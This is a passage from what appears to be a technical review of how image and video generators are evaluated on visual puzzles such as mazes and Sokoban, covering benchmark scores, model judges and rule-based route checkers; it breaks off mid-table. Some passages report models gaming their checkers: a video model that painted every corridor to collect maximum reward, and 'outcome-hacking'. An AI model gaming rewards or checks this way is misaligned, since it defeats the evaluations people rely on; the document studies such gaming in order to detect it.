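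A *model judge*, meaning a model that grades other models' outputs, then compared each answer with the reference. The judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash. It gave marks from 0 to 5 for visual quality (VQ), structural alignment with the reference (SA) and correct reasoning (RC), and the researchers averaged three rounds of grading. They combined the marks as

score = 0.15·VQ + 0.20·SA + 0.65·RC

and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. This is not the percentage of puzzles solved. A clean, well-aligned picture of a wrong answer could get up to 35 points.

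| Model | DINO (higher is better) | CLIP (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Rubric score, nine puzzle types | Rubric score, all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 63.25 | 59.71 | 64.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 75.79 | 53.40 | 58.08 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 66.44 | 37.57 | 43.77 |
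| FLUX.2 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 87.29 | 26.35 | 31.31 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 77.38 | 20.79 | 25.71 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 62.85 | 20.66 | 21.48 |
| BAGEL | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 97.46 | 16.76 | 16.68 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 (video) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 65.84 | 21.56 | – |
| Wan2.2 (video) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 72.06 | 20.73 | – |

VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the video generator Wan2.2 with extra training on reasoning tasks, had the best DINO, CLIP and LPIPS scores of all nine models. But its rubric score was 21.56, while Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 59.71 on the same puzzles. Gemini's score rises to 64.57 when two more puzzle types are included, which the video models could not attempt because they accept only one input image. Emu3.5 had the best FID score, although its rubric score was even lower than VBVR-Wan2.2's.

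Liu and colleagues attribute the video models' high similarity scores to the consistency of their frames. If the last frame still looks like the unsolved puzzle, it will often look like the solved one too, just as the blank maze in the example resembled the reference. The researchers report no null control, though one would be easy to run. Scoring the unsolved puzzles against the reference answers would show how much similarity a model gets by returning the puzzle unchanged.

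The comparison with the video models may also be slightly uneven. The paper does not restrict the similarity scores to the nine shared types, so the image generators' averages may include the two types in which a right answer can look nothing like the reference. Similarity scores are not always misleading, since DINO and CLIP rank the three proprietary image generators in the same order as the rubric does. The scores fail when a model can produce something close to the reference without solving the puzzle.

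### A wrong solution or a bad drawing

When a red line crosses a wall, the model may have chosen a wrong route, or it may have chosen the right one and drawn it carelessly. Zhao, Song and Wang (2026), in *GenPuzzle*, list four requirements for a correct output, which help to separate these cases:

1. *Logical validity:* the solution obeys the rules of the puzzle.
2. *Visual execution:* the picture draws the solution accurately.
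3. *Input preservation:* everything that should stay the same does.
4. *Instruction compliance:* the output does what the instruction asked.

In the 5 by 5 maze, a neat line through the middle of a wall cell fails on validity. A line that follows the correct cells but strays a few pixels over a wall fails on execution. A model that erases a wall to make room for its route fails on preservation, and one that draws the right route in blue instead of the specified red fails on compliance.

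Matchstick puzzles show why all four matter. The model has to move a set number of matchsticks to make a false equation true. Zhao and colleagues found many outputs with true equations but more or fewer matchsticks than before. These would pass a check of the arithmetic alone. In other outputs, the edit looked plausible but moved the wrong number of sticks.

Checking a picture against the four requirements shows what is wrong with it, but not always the cause. A line that clips a corner could come from a bad plan or a bad drawing. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues had each system answer 200 of their puzzles in words, draw the answer directly, draw it from its own written answer, and draw it from a correct written answer that the researchers supplied. If a system solves puzzles badly but draws well, the correct answer should help a lot.

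Giving the systems the correct answer helped some much more than others. Two systems used the same language model, Qwen3.5, to write the answer, but different image generators to draw it. With the correct answer supplied, the score of the system using Emu3.5 rose from 32.8 to 52.0. The score of the system using Qwen-Image-Edit went from 37.3 to 39.0, a change within the margin of error, so its main weakness was turning a written answer into a picture. Even with the correct answer, no system averaged more than 64.0. On 4.5 to 9.9 per cent of puzzles, depending on the system, the system answered correctly in words and drew the answer correctly when given it, but failed when it had to produce the picture from the puzzle alone.

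A smaller test checked how well Gemini 3.1 Flash Image could describe puzzles, solve them in words and draw the answers. The model correctly described 83 per cent of the visual-spatial puzzles, which include mazes. It solved 80 per cent of those in words, but drew an acceptable answer for only 20 per cent of the ones it had solved. On analogies between things such as animals or sports, it solved a third and drew an acceptable answer for every one of those. Each of these percentages comes from a handful of cases, because the test used 100 puzzles across 11 types. Still, a wrong maze drawing is poor evidence that a model could not find the route.

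### How many puzzles the models solve

GenPuzzle has 2,005 problems in 12 categories that count equally toward the final score. Zhao and colleagues tested three recent image generators. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 40.57 out of 100, Google's Nano Banana 2.0 scored 32.37 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 29.41.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. Seedream scored 96.15 on 4 by 4 Sudoku but 2.07 on spatial construction. Matchstick puzzles allow no partial credit, so their scores convert directly into the number of puzzles solved. Out of 300, Seedream solved 32, Nano Banana 2.0 solved nine and GPT Image 2 solved one.

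The maze scores need more caution because a score of 33 could mean that a model solved a third of the mazes perfectly or that it got one point for every maze. Each maze receives 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, which the researchers rescale to 100. All three models scored between 28 and 34 at all three levels of difficulty. If they were solving a third of the mazes, we would expect them to score noticeably higher on the beginners' mazes. The flat scores suggest that many of the points were partial credit for routes that did not work.

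*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates appearance from success more clearly. It tested more than 20 models on 918 tasks, including physical and scientific problems as well as puzzles. A model judge gave each final image a pass or fail on four points: whether it preserved the background, obeyed the rules, looked good and matched the reference solution. The best model was Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image. Its images passed on visual quality 95.1 per cent of the time and on the solution 46.4 per cent of the time. For GPT-image-1, the figures were 87.6 and 13.4 per cent.

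Averaging the four marks can rank a model above another that solved more tasks. Lumina-DiMOO preserved the background more often than any other model (73.3 per cent) and had an average of 34.0, but it solved only 1.4 per cent of the tasks. The video generator Sora 2 Pro solved 10.1 per cent and had an average of 17.8.

On mazes alone, 98 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's answers passed on visual quality and 50 per cent passed on rules, but only 11 per cent matched the solution. Han and colleagues then showed that training can remove much of this weakness in an open model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which initially solved 2 per cent of the mazes. They trained it on 10,000 mazes of 8 by 8 cells. Training on solved examples raised its success rate to 39 per cent. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, then raised it to 97 per cent.

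The test mazes ranged from 2 by 2 to 7 by 7 cells, so the model could not have looked up whole mazes from its training set. This rules out the simplest kind of table program described in the introduction, but the pictures don't show which method the model learned instead.

### How model judges work

Nearly all these results depend on model judges, whose prompts vary a great deal. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest. Its BabyVision-Gen test has 280 puzzles based on visual skills that children develop early, such as following a line or spotting the odd one out. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, receives the puzzle, a solution marked by people, the model's output and a short criterion for that type of puzzle. It must ignore differences of style and reply only "true" or "false". An unclear answer counts as false. By this standard, Nano Banana Pro solved 18.3 per cent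 of the puzzles on average over three runs. None of the three models tested solved any of the 18 mazes.

Besides the puzzle, the output and a reference, GenPuzzle's judge gets notes on the puzzle, a marking scheme and a list of fatal errors, such as an illegal move in a board game. The marking scheme for board games gives 45 of 100 points for logic and 20 for leaving the other pieces alone.

The choice of marking scheme can greatly affect the result. RIG-Bench takes its 131 visual-spatial puzzles from BabyVision, and Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 68.51 on them. In BabyVision-Gen, the same model solved no more than 35.4 per cent of any puzzle type. The 35 points RIG-Bench gives for quality and alignment can't explain the whole difference. Even if every picture got all 35, the model would need more than half of the reasoning marks on average to reach 68.51. The rest of the difference must come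 from partial credit for reasoning, differences between the puzzles and instructions, or mistakes by the judges.

### How often judges agree with people

To check their judge, Chen and colleagues had annotators with doctoral-level training grade all 280 outputs from Nano Banana Pro. The judge's grades matched the annotators' on 269 outputs (96.1 per cent).

BabyVision's judge agreed with the human annotators on 269 of 280 outputs, or 96.1 per cent. Because most of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 205, or 73.2 per cent. BabyVision's judge accepted 67 of the 75 answers that people considered right and only three of the 205 that they considered wrong. Correcting for chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

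There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, the judge's pass rate in the check was 25.0 per cent, well above the model's reported average of 18.3 per cent (standard deviation 2.2 points), and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Second, the judge passed no maze drawings in the main results, so its overall agreement rate is weak evidence that it would recognize a correct route.

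In a broader check by Liu and colleagues, twelve people graded outputs from all nine models on 500 puzzles without knowing which model had produced them. Their scores had a correlation of 0.766 with the judge's, and both ranked the nine models in the same order. However, the correlation was 0.90 for pictures of a shared interaction and only 0.54 for geometric analogies, where a shape may need to be rotated or reflected. The judge was therefore good at ranking models but much less reliable at grading a single geometric answer.

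A Gemini model judging other Gemini models might also favour them. When the researchers repeated the grading with Qwen3.5, its scores had a similar correlation with people's, at 0.791. The two judges ranked only three of the 36 possible pairs of models in a different order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.833.

GenPuzzle's check has a different limitation. Zhao and colleagues compared three candidate judges with people on 36 average scores, one for each image generator in each category. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was off by 5.68 points on average, while Qwen3-VL was off by 23.55 and scored outputs far too generously. But averages can hide errors on individual images, since passing one bad maze and failing one good one leaves the average unchanged. The researchers therefore do not claim that their scores are reliable for single images.

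### Where judges go wrong

Zhao and colleagues report that judges may misread thin lines, small symbols and ambiguous geometric marks, the details that determine whether a route crosses a wall or an equation is true. The judge they chose also scored each of the three generators about 3 points higher than people did.

A small trial of RIG-Bench also suggests that the model judge's scores are generous. Three people each answered 66 of the puzzles by drawing the answer or finding a suitable picture on the web. Manual checking found 92.9 per cent of their answers correct, while the model judge gave an average score of 97.3. If both figures cover the same answers, the incorrect ones must have scored at least 62 on average, even if every correct one got full marks. Some of that may be fair credit for partly correct answers, but a picture that scores 62 could easily be mistaken for a solution.

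Grading errors matter most when success is rare. In *ViGoR-Bench*, 14 of the 18 models that produced a final image with no visible steps solved fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks. The benchmark's judge agreed with human experts on 78.6 per cent of its pass-or-fail marks for final images, so small differences between these models may reflect such errors.

### Puzzles with several right answers

The second route in the 5 by 5 maze is valid, but BabyVision-Gen's judge would have to reject it, because its criterion for mazes requires "the EXACT SAME route as ground truth". The human annotators also graded outputs against the reference solution, so the 96.1 per cent agreement doesn't show whether this rule is fair. The rule is harmless in a maze with only one route. Chen and colleagues had two experts confirm that each original question had an unambiguous answer, but that doesn't guarantee a single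 route. For example, a question about which exit a maze leads to can have one answer even if two paths reach that exit.

Han and colleagues avoid the problem by generating mazes and other abstract puzzles with unique solutions. Matching the reference is then a reasonable test of validity, if the judge can see the match. However, the test leaves out puzzles in which a model has to choose among several good answers.

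When a puzzle in GenPuzzle has several solutions, Zhao and colleagues treat the reference as one example and instruct the judge to accept any other answer that obeys the rules. This is fairer to the model but harder for the judge, which can no longer just compare two pictures. When Han and colleagues removed the reference, their judge's agreement with experts on final images fell from 78.6 to 70.5 per cent.

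A program could check an unfamiliar solution without this loss if it can read the picture correctly. GenPuzzle uses programs only for Sudoku and nonograms (grids in which number clues determine which cells to fill). A program transcribes the picture into a grid, then checks the rows, columns and clues. These puzzles have unique solutions, so comparing the grid with the reference would work almost as well. Mazes and tangrams (puzzles in which the player arranges set pieces into a shape) would benefit more from a program because they can have several solutions, but GenPuzzle leaves both to the model judge.

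Some RIG-Bench tasks have no rules that a program could check, such as requests for another pair of shoes in the same style or for what happens next in a scene. FLUX.2 averaged 47.7 on these open-ended tasks and 21.4 on puzzles with a fixed answer, and Liu and colleagues conclude that open-ended tasks are more forgiving. A model can do well on them by producing a plausible picture, which image generators learn to do anyway. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with people's scores on the style tasks, the lowest for any type of puzzle, so these higher scores are also among the least certain.

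## Maze solutions generated as video, and the programs that check them

A video of a solved maze usually shows a ball travelling from the start to the exit. A program can check the solution without a model judge by tracking the ball and comparing its route with the walls. The motion looks more like reasoning than a still image does, because viewers seem to be watching the model find its way. The program can check whether the route is valid, but not whether the model worked it out in the order the ball follows.

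### The chain-of-frames claim

Language models often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed that generating successive frames might similarly help video models solve visual problems, and called this a *chain of frames*. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, gave the company's video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, without training it for the task.

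In the maze test, a red circle had to slide along white corridors to a green circle without crossing a wall, and a program checked the path. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of the 5-by-5 mazes when given ten attempts at each. Its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14 per cent, and mostly failed by making illegal moves early in the video.

Nano Banana, an image editor that produces a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, although it solved no irregular ones. Solving a rectangular maze therefore doesn't require a chain of frames. Veo's public interface uses a language model to rewrite instructions, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably supplied some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles. That explanation is less likely for mazes, because they found that a language model on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the image.

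### Four ways to score a route

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning via Video*, built a larger test called VR-Bench, with 7,920 videos of five types of puzzle: regular mazes, mazes with curved paths, three-dimensional mazes, fields of traps, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box onto a target. A solver finds the shortest solution to each puzzle, and a program turns it into an eight-second reference video. The researchers used some of these videos to train Wan-R1, a version of the open video model Wan2.2. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a later model that has the same name but was trained with reinforcement learning.

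VR-Bench's scoring program tracks the moving object and compares its path with the reference at *n* points spaced evenly along the route, so the object's speed doesn't matter. It computes four scores:

- *Success rate* (SR) is the share of videos in which the object ends in the goal region.
- *Exact match* (EM) is the share in which all *n* points agree with the reference.
- *Precision rate* (PR) is the number of points that agree before the first error, divided by *n*.
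- *Step deviation* (SD) is L/L* − 1, where L is the length of the generated path and L* that of the reference. The program computes it only for videos that reach the goal.

A model judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether the object moves continuously and whether the maze stays the same. The table gives the results for regular mazes as percentages, except for the judge's score.

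| Model | SR | EM | PR | SD | Judge's score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora-2 | 75.0 | 1.4 | 45.1 | 302.9 | 3.9 |
| Seedance-1.0-pro | 75.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 162.3 | 3.0 |
| MiniMax-Hailuo-2.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 464.0 | 3.5 |
| Veo-3.1-pro | 47.2 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 140.7 | 2.5 |
| Wan-R1 | 76.4 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 10.3 | 4.2 |

OpenAI's Sora-2 has almost as high a success rate as Wan-R1. But its successful paths are on average about four times as long as the reference path, and almost none match it. None of the four scores directly measures validity. Success rate depends only on where the ball ends up, so a ball that rolls straight through the walls to the exit counts as a success. Under exact match, a legal route counts as a failure if it differs from the reference.

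### A route checker, step by step

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sketch, Don't Paint*, wrote a checker that tests the route itself. For VR-Bench's mazes, it works like this:

1. *Track the ball.* A standard tracking program, CSRT, starts from the ball's position in the first frame and locates it in each later frame.
2. *Map positions to cells.* This turns a long series of pixel positions into a short list of grid cells.
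3. *Remove jitter.* When the ball is near the edge of a cell, small tracking errors can make the list flicker between two neighbours. The checker cuts out these loops.
4. *Complete the last move.* If the video ends while the ball is entering the exit from the next cell, the checker adds the exit to the list.
5. *Test the route against the maze.* It must begin where the ball begins, reach the exit, and enter no wall or trap.
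6. *Compare its length with the shortest route.*

The video passes when its list of cells, c₀, c₁, …, cₘ, begins at the start, ends at the exit, contains only open cells, and has m = d, where d is the number of moves in the shortest route.

Because of the last condition, a route must be optimal as well as valid to pass. In the 5 by 5 maze from the previous section, both routes round the outer ring take eight moves, so both pass. If the exit were one cell further along the ring, one route would take seven moves and the other nine, and the longer route would fail even though it obeyed every rule of the maze.

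Removing jitter could also hide a real error. Suppose the list is A, B, C, B, D, and C is a wall. If the checker treats the visit to C as jitter and removes it, the remaining path, A, B, D, is legal. Testing for walls before removing loops would catch the error, but it would also reject videos in which the path was legal and the tracker mistakenly placed it in a wall.

Even the fourth step, which seems trivial, affects the results. Lu and colleagues found that 74.4 per cent of Wan-R1's videos of regular mazes showed a shortest route when they included that step, and 66.4 per cent when they left it out.

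### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Lu and colleagues rescored the Sora-2 videos that Wan and colleagues had released. Although 75.0 per cent of the videos ended at the goal, only 23.6 per cent followed a valid route. If both figures cover the benchmark's 72 regular-maze levels, that is 54 apparent successes and 17 valid routes. The model judge's average score for Sora-2 on these mazes, 3.9 out of 5, had not revealed the problem either.

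Exact match makes the opposite error and rejects correct solutions. It accepted only 3.7 per cent of the Wan-R1 videos that Lu and colleagues had found to be optimal. The rule allows an error of 1 per cent of the frame's width, or about five pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide, so a ball that keeps to one side of a corridor can fail. However, 3.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with VR-Bench's own results, in which 33.3 per cent of all Wan-R1's regular-maze videos were exact matches, and neither paper explains the difference.

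### Painted routes

Some video models paint the route onto the maze instead of moving a ball along it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained one called VideoRLVR. They first trained a version of Wan2.2 on solution videos, then used a checker to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. For mazes, the reward was

R = R(connection) × R(walls),

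where the first factor measures how well the paint connects the start to the goal and the second falls when paint covers a wall. Multiplying them means that a model can't make up for crossing walls by reaching the exit. On 1,000 new mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1 to 72.2 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how closely the painted pixels matched a reference solution. They used F1, a score that combines the share of the paint that belongs on the route with the share of the route that the model painted. Kling V3 and Sora 2 had similar F1 scores, 19.2 and 16.5 out of 100, but Kling V3 solved 23.5 per cent of the mazes and Sora 2 only 3.1 per cent. As with still images, resemblance to the reference was a poor guide to whether a model had solved the puzzle.

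A video could earn the maximum reward without showing a route through the maze. Training normally included a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far from its original state. When the researchers removed the penalty, one resulting video had paint in every corridor. It earned the maximum reward because the paint connected the start to the goal and touched no walls. Restoring the penalty makes such videos less likely, but it doesn't help the checker recognize them.

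Lu and colleagues' checker for painted mazes rejects some videos that paint every open cell. It finds the cells whose colour changed between the first and last frames, then looks for the shortest painted path from start to goal. If fewer than half of the painted cells lie on that path, it classifies the video as showing no route. For example, a fully painted maze with 100 open cells fails if its solution uses 30. The rule would miss a fully painted maze whose solution uses more than half of the open cells.

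Because this checker compares only the first and last frames, it would return the same result if the model painted the route backwards or all at once. Comparing those two frames is enough for a painted maze, where the finished line is the answer, but in Sokoban a box can reach its target by an illegal push. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) calls a correct result from a flawed process *outcome-hacking*, and measures it as the difference between accuracy judged from the last frame and accuracy judged from the whole video. Zhu and colleagues' Sokoban checker tests each movement of the player and the boxes throughout the video.

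### Tasks without a grid

Many processes are too irregular for a program of this kind to check. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on 27 tasks, including untying a knot, most of which start from realistic images. A model judge first decides whether the video completes the task fully, partly or not at all. It then counts how often the video breaks each rule on a list, and a rule broken x times gets 1/(x + 1) of its points. The final score is the completion mark multiplied by the average over the rules. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100.

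This score isn't the share of tasks Seedance 2.0 solved, because invalid videos can also earn points. Suppose a task has four rules, and a video reaches the goal but crosses one wall. The video gets full points for three rules and half for the fourth. Its average for the rules is 0.875, so it keeps 87.5 per cent of its score despite being invalid. He and colleagues also calculate a strict success rate, which counts only videos with perfect marks for both completion and rules.

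A judge may also miss a violation that happens between the frames it receives. If it sees four frames a second of a video that has 24, it gets only every sixth frame, and a ball can cross a thin wall in the gap. To catch such violations, He and colleagues have the judge flag suspicious moments and recheck them at eight frames a second. This raised its agreement with people on which of two videos was better from 69.5 to 73.2 per cent. The choice of judge mattered far more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Gemini 3 Flash, agreement was 47.9 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

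### Testing the checkers

Rule-based checkers can also be wrong. The simplest way to test one is to run it on solutions known to be correct. Lu and colleagues found that VR-Bench's success rule rejected 25 per cent of the benchmark's own reference videos for Sokoban, and that VideoRLVR's checker rejected 15 per cent of its own references. They don't say why. One possible reason for the Sokoban errors is that VR-Bench tracks the player, who finishes next to the target, rather than the box, which ends up on it.

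A checker that accepted everything would pass this test, so checkers also need testing on solutions known to be wrong. The easiest way to make these is to damage the references. A programmer could move one step of the route into a wall, make the ball vanish and reappear further on, stop it one cell short of the exit, or paint every corridor. The set should also include the unsolved maze as a null control. Models may fail in ways that nobody thought to imitate, such as a ball splitting in two, so people should also label a sample of real outputs.

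These tests give two error rates. If a checker wrongly rejects a share r of valid videos and wrongly accepts a share a of invalid ones, then a model that produces a share s of valid videos will score

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

Lu and colleagues report both rates for VR-Bench's Sokoban rule because it also accepted 42 per cent of Wan-R1's videos with illegal box routes. If the rule rejects 25 per cent of legal videos (r = 0.25) and accepts 42 per cent of illegal ones (a = 0.42), a model with legal box routes in 80 per cent of its videos would score 68.4 per cent, and one with legal routes in half would score 58.5 per cent. A real difference of 30 percentage points would therefore appear as about 10.

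The choice of checker can even affect whether a new method seems to work. Most video models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, typically 50. Lu and colleagues' method, *sketch-and-vote*, generates several rough videos with eight steps each, ignores any that show no complete solution, and stops when three agree on a route. The table compares it with a single video made with the full number of steps, showing the percentage counted as correct under each scoring rule.

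| Model and puzzle | Scoring rule | One full video | Sketch-and-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-R1, mazes | Lu and colleagues | 74.4 | 84.0 |
| Wan-R1, mazes | VR-Bench success rate | 70.3 | 79.5 |
| Wan-R1, Sokoban | Lu and colleagues | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Wan-R1, Sokoban | VR-Bench success rate | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| VideoRLVR, mazes | Lu and colleagues | 64.7 | 86.8 |
| VideoRLVR, mazes | VideoRLVR's own checker | 70.7 | 76.8 |

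VideoRLVR's improvement is 22.1 points under Lu and colleagues' rule and 6.1 under the original one. The original checker gave the full videos a higher score, even though it rejects some correct solutions. If it rejected 15 per cent of the model's correct videos, as it did with the references, the remaining correct videos would contribute only about 55 of the 70.7 points. The other 16 or so would have to come from videos that failed Lu and colleagues' checker. The original checker may have accepted bad routes, or the new one may have rejected good routes surrounded by stray paint.

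Lu and colleagues' checker accepted all the reference videos, but they report no test on videos known to be wrong. Their Sokoban checker follows only the box. It requires that the player could have reached each pushing position, but it might still accept a video in which the player walked through a wall to get there. The low figure for Sora-2 is probably roughly right, given how often Wan and colleagues saw balls break through walls, but its precision is unknown because the checker's rate of false acceptances is unknown.

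A checker programmed with the rules but not the solution can also improve a model's answers. In Sokoban, different rough videos often repeat the same illegal push, so voting alone doesn't help. When Lu and colleagues discarded videos with illegal pushes before the vote, sketch-and-vote solved 84.7 per cent of the levels, up from 77.9 per cent without the filter.

### The same distinction in chemistry

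Chemists face a similar problem when they test molecular docking programs, which predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits into a protein. The usual score is the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and measured positions of the small molecule's atoms. A prediction within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) counts as a success, even if it has impossible bond lengths or atoms that overlap with the protein.

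PoseBusters, a set of checks that Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane released in 2023, tests for such errors separately. Some errors are also hard to repair. For example, small movements of the atoms can't correct a prediction that contains the mirror image of part of the molecule. Such a prediction can be close to the right answer and still be invalid, like a maze route that follows most of the reference route but crosses a wall.

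### What a valid video leaves open

A typical video model generates all its frames together, and each step of noise removal changes the whole video. So, contrary to the chain-of-frames idea, the model may not have worked out the later turns after the earlier ones, even if the video passes every check and shows the ball taking the shortest route from the start to the exit.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the solution forms over the denoising steps, not from one frame to the next. They worked mainly with a version of Wan2.2 trained on reasoning tasks. Replacing every frame with fresh noise at a single step lowered the model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Putting noise into one frame at every step lowered it much less.

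The first intervention wipes out the whole video, so the large drop is unsurprising. The small drop is more informative because the second intervention damages only one frame, and if each frame depended on the one before it, that damage should spoil every later frame. The model could apparently fill in the missing frame from the frames before and after it.

Other experiments suggest that models settle on a route early. In the examples in *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), the route is visible by the fifth step and its general course changes little afterwards. Lu and colleagues found that Wan-R1's eight-step and 50-step videos showed the same route in 69.4 per cent of mazes. Two 50-step videos that started from different noise agreed about as often, at 72.2 per cent. An eight-step video also removes all the noise, but in larger steps, so the 42 additional steps seem to have mostly improved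 the picture.

To see what happens at each step, Wang and colleagues drew the model's current estimate of the finished video. At noise level s, the model works on

xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁,

a mixture of the clean video x₀ and pure noise x₁. It predicts the difference v = x₁ − x₀, so xₛ − s·v gives its estimate of x₀. In early steps, these estimates often showed several routes through a maze at once, and all but one then faded. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a search that explores several solutions and discards the bad ones. They saw overlapping candidates in 72 per cent of 200 examples from various tasks.

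These estimates are also renderings, and they have a simpler explanation. Training of this kind teaches a model to predict the average of all the clean videos that could have produced the noisy one. If two routes are still possible, the average shows both faintly, and one fades as the noise clears, whether or not the model compared them. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates make sense for the task and are more common in the model trained for reasoning than in general video generators. But an average of plausible solutions would also make sense for the task, and training on reasoning tasks could increase the share of possible videos that are plausible solutions.

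The papers also disagree about whether models correct their mistakes along the way. Wang and colleagues give examples of wrong early answers that later became right. The paper by He and colleagues labels the visible solution at successive stages in four open models. The solution changed from wrong to right in less than 1 per cent of cases at every stage, and between steps 10 and 20 it changed from one wrong solution to another in 24.8 per cent. Corrections happen, but they seem too rare to explain how these models usually reach a right answer.

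Moving the walls, as in the introduction's test of two maze programs, would give better evidence than another picture. If the model started from the same initial noise and produced a valid detour, that would show that its route depends on the walls. Researchers would still have to change the model's internal states during the first few steps, before the route becomes visible, to find out how it uses the walls.

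## Images a model draws while it reasons

A video generator's answer is the video, so researchers can't remove the video and still get an answer. Some other models write text, draw an image, read that image and then answer in words. With these models, researchers can remove or replace the image and see whether the answer changes. The results depend heavily on the model and the task. One model needs its drawings to plan a route, but without them it does about equally well on four other benchmarks and better on another.

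### Alternating text and images

*Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method named Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT). In its maze task, a model receives a picture of a maze, a starting point and a list of moves, and must name the place where the moves end. The model writes a step, draws the maze as it looks after that step, and repeats this until it answers.

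Write x for the question and its picture, zᵢ for the i-th piece of text and vᵢ for the i-th image. The model draws each image from the distribution

P(vᵢ | z₁, v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁, zᵢ)

and then the next piece of text from

P(zᵢ₊₁ | x, z₁, v₁, …, zᵢ, vᵢ).

Under the second formula, the text can depend on every image so far but doesn't have to depend on any of them, because the model also has the question and everything it has already written.

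Li and colleagues claim that "visual thought provides a more direct and interpretable way to track the reasoning process" than matching written coordinates to places in a picture. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes explicit visual reasoning as an effort to make a model's reasoning "transparent and interpretable".

The evidence in Li and colleagues' paper is mostly about accuracy. They trained versions of one model, Anole-7B, on the maze task and two others. In the printer task, the model predicts what happens when an agent tries to carry a printer to a table. In the frozen-lake task, it predicts whether a series of moves ends in a hole. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers.

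| Training | Maze | Printer | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Reason in text, with coordinates and a written layout | 97.9 | 98.1 | 61.5 |
| Train on text and images, but produce only text | 86.8 | 84.1 | 64.6 |
| MVoT | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |

The frozen lake was the only task where drawing beat text, and 90.8 per cent of the text model's mistakes there came from misplacing holes. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) argues that models can solve mazes like these well enough without visual steps, and the second row supports this. On the maze, a model that saw images in training but drew none got about 70 per cent of MVoT's improvement over answering directly (third row), so much of the benefit there may come from training on pictures rather than drawing them before answering.

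Li and colleagues also gave their model's drawings to GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose from 73.9 to 85.6 per cent on the maze and from 46.6 to 80.2 per cent on the frozen lake, compared with reasoning in text alone. The drawings therefore contained information that GPT-4o could use, but this result doesn't show whether the model that drew them used it too.

More accurate drawings also accompanied more accurate answers. Li and colleagues added a training penalty for predicting pieces of an image that look very different from the correct ones. With the penalty, 93.4 per cent of the maze drawings showed the latest move correctly, compared with 63.9 per cent without it, and the share of correct answers rose from 74.7 to 93.0 per cent. But the penalty changed the whole model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the drawings themselves improved the answers.

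### Drawings and crops

Many models that "think with images" select a rectangle in a photograph rather than draw a new image. A program then cuts out the rectangle, enlarges it and adds it to the text so far. Because the crop's pixels come from the original photograph, it can't show an object that wasn't there, though it can miss the object in question.

A generated image can show things that no crop could, such as a maze after the next move or, for a robot, a future scene. But any part of a generated image can be wrong, so its contents need to be checked, whereas a crop only needs to be checked for whether it covers the right place. In both cases, the model's answer may not depend on the image.

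### Taking the drawing away

Lu and colleagues, whose route checker appeared in the previous section, tested the drawings of an open model called ThinkMorph. They kept the question and the text before the image fixed and changed only what came next:

- *Full image:* ThinkMorph turns random noise into an image in its usual 49 steps.
- *New noise:* it draws another full image from different noise.
- *Few steps:* it starts from the original noise but takes only eight, four or one step.
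- *Omission:* it gets no image and continues straight to the rest of its text.
- *Input copy:* the original picture takes the drawing's place.
- *Gray canvas:* a plain gray image takes the drawing's place.
- *Raw noise:* the noise itself takes the drawing's place.

The researchers used six benchmarks. In VSP, the model plans a route across a grid with holes in it. VisPuzzle and BLINK-Jigsaw are jigsaw puzzles, and MMVP asks about details in photographs. ChartQA asks about bar charts, and VStar asks about small objects in large photographs. Four of the benchmarks went through the full set of tests, with these percentages of correct answers:

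| What ThinkMorph received | VSP | VisPuzzle | BLINK-Jigsaw | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 72.2 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| New noise | 71.2 | 72.3 | 64.7 | 81.0 |
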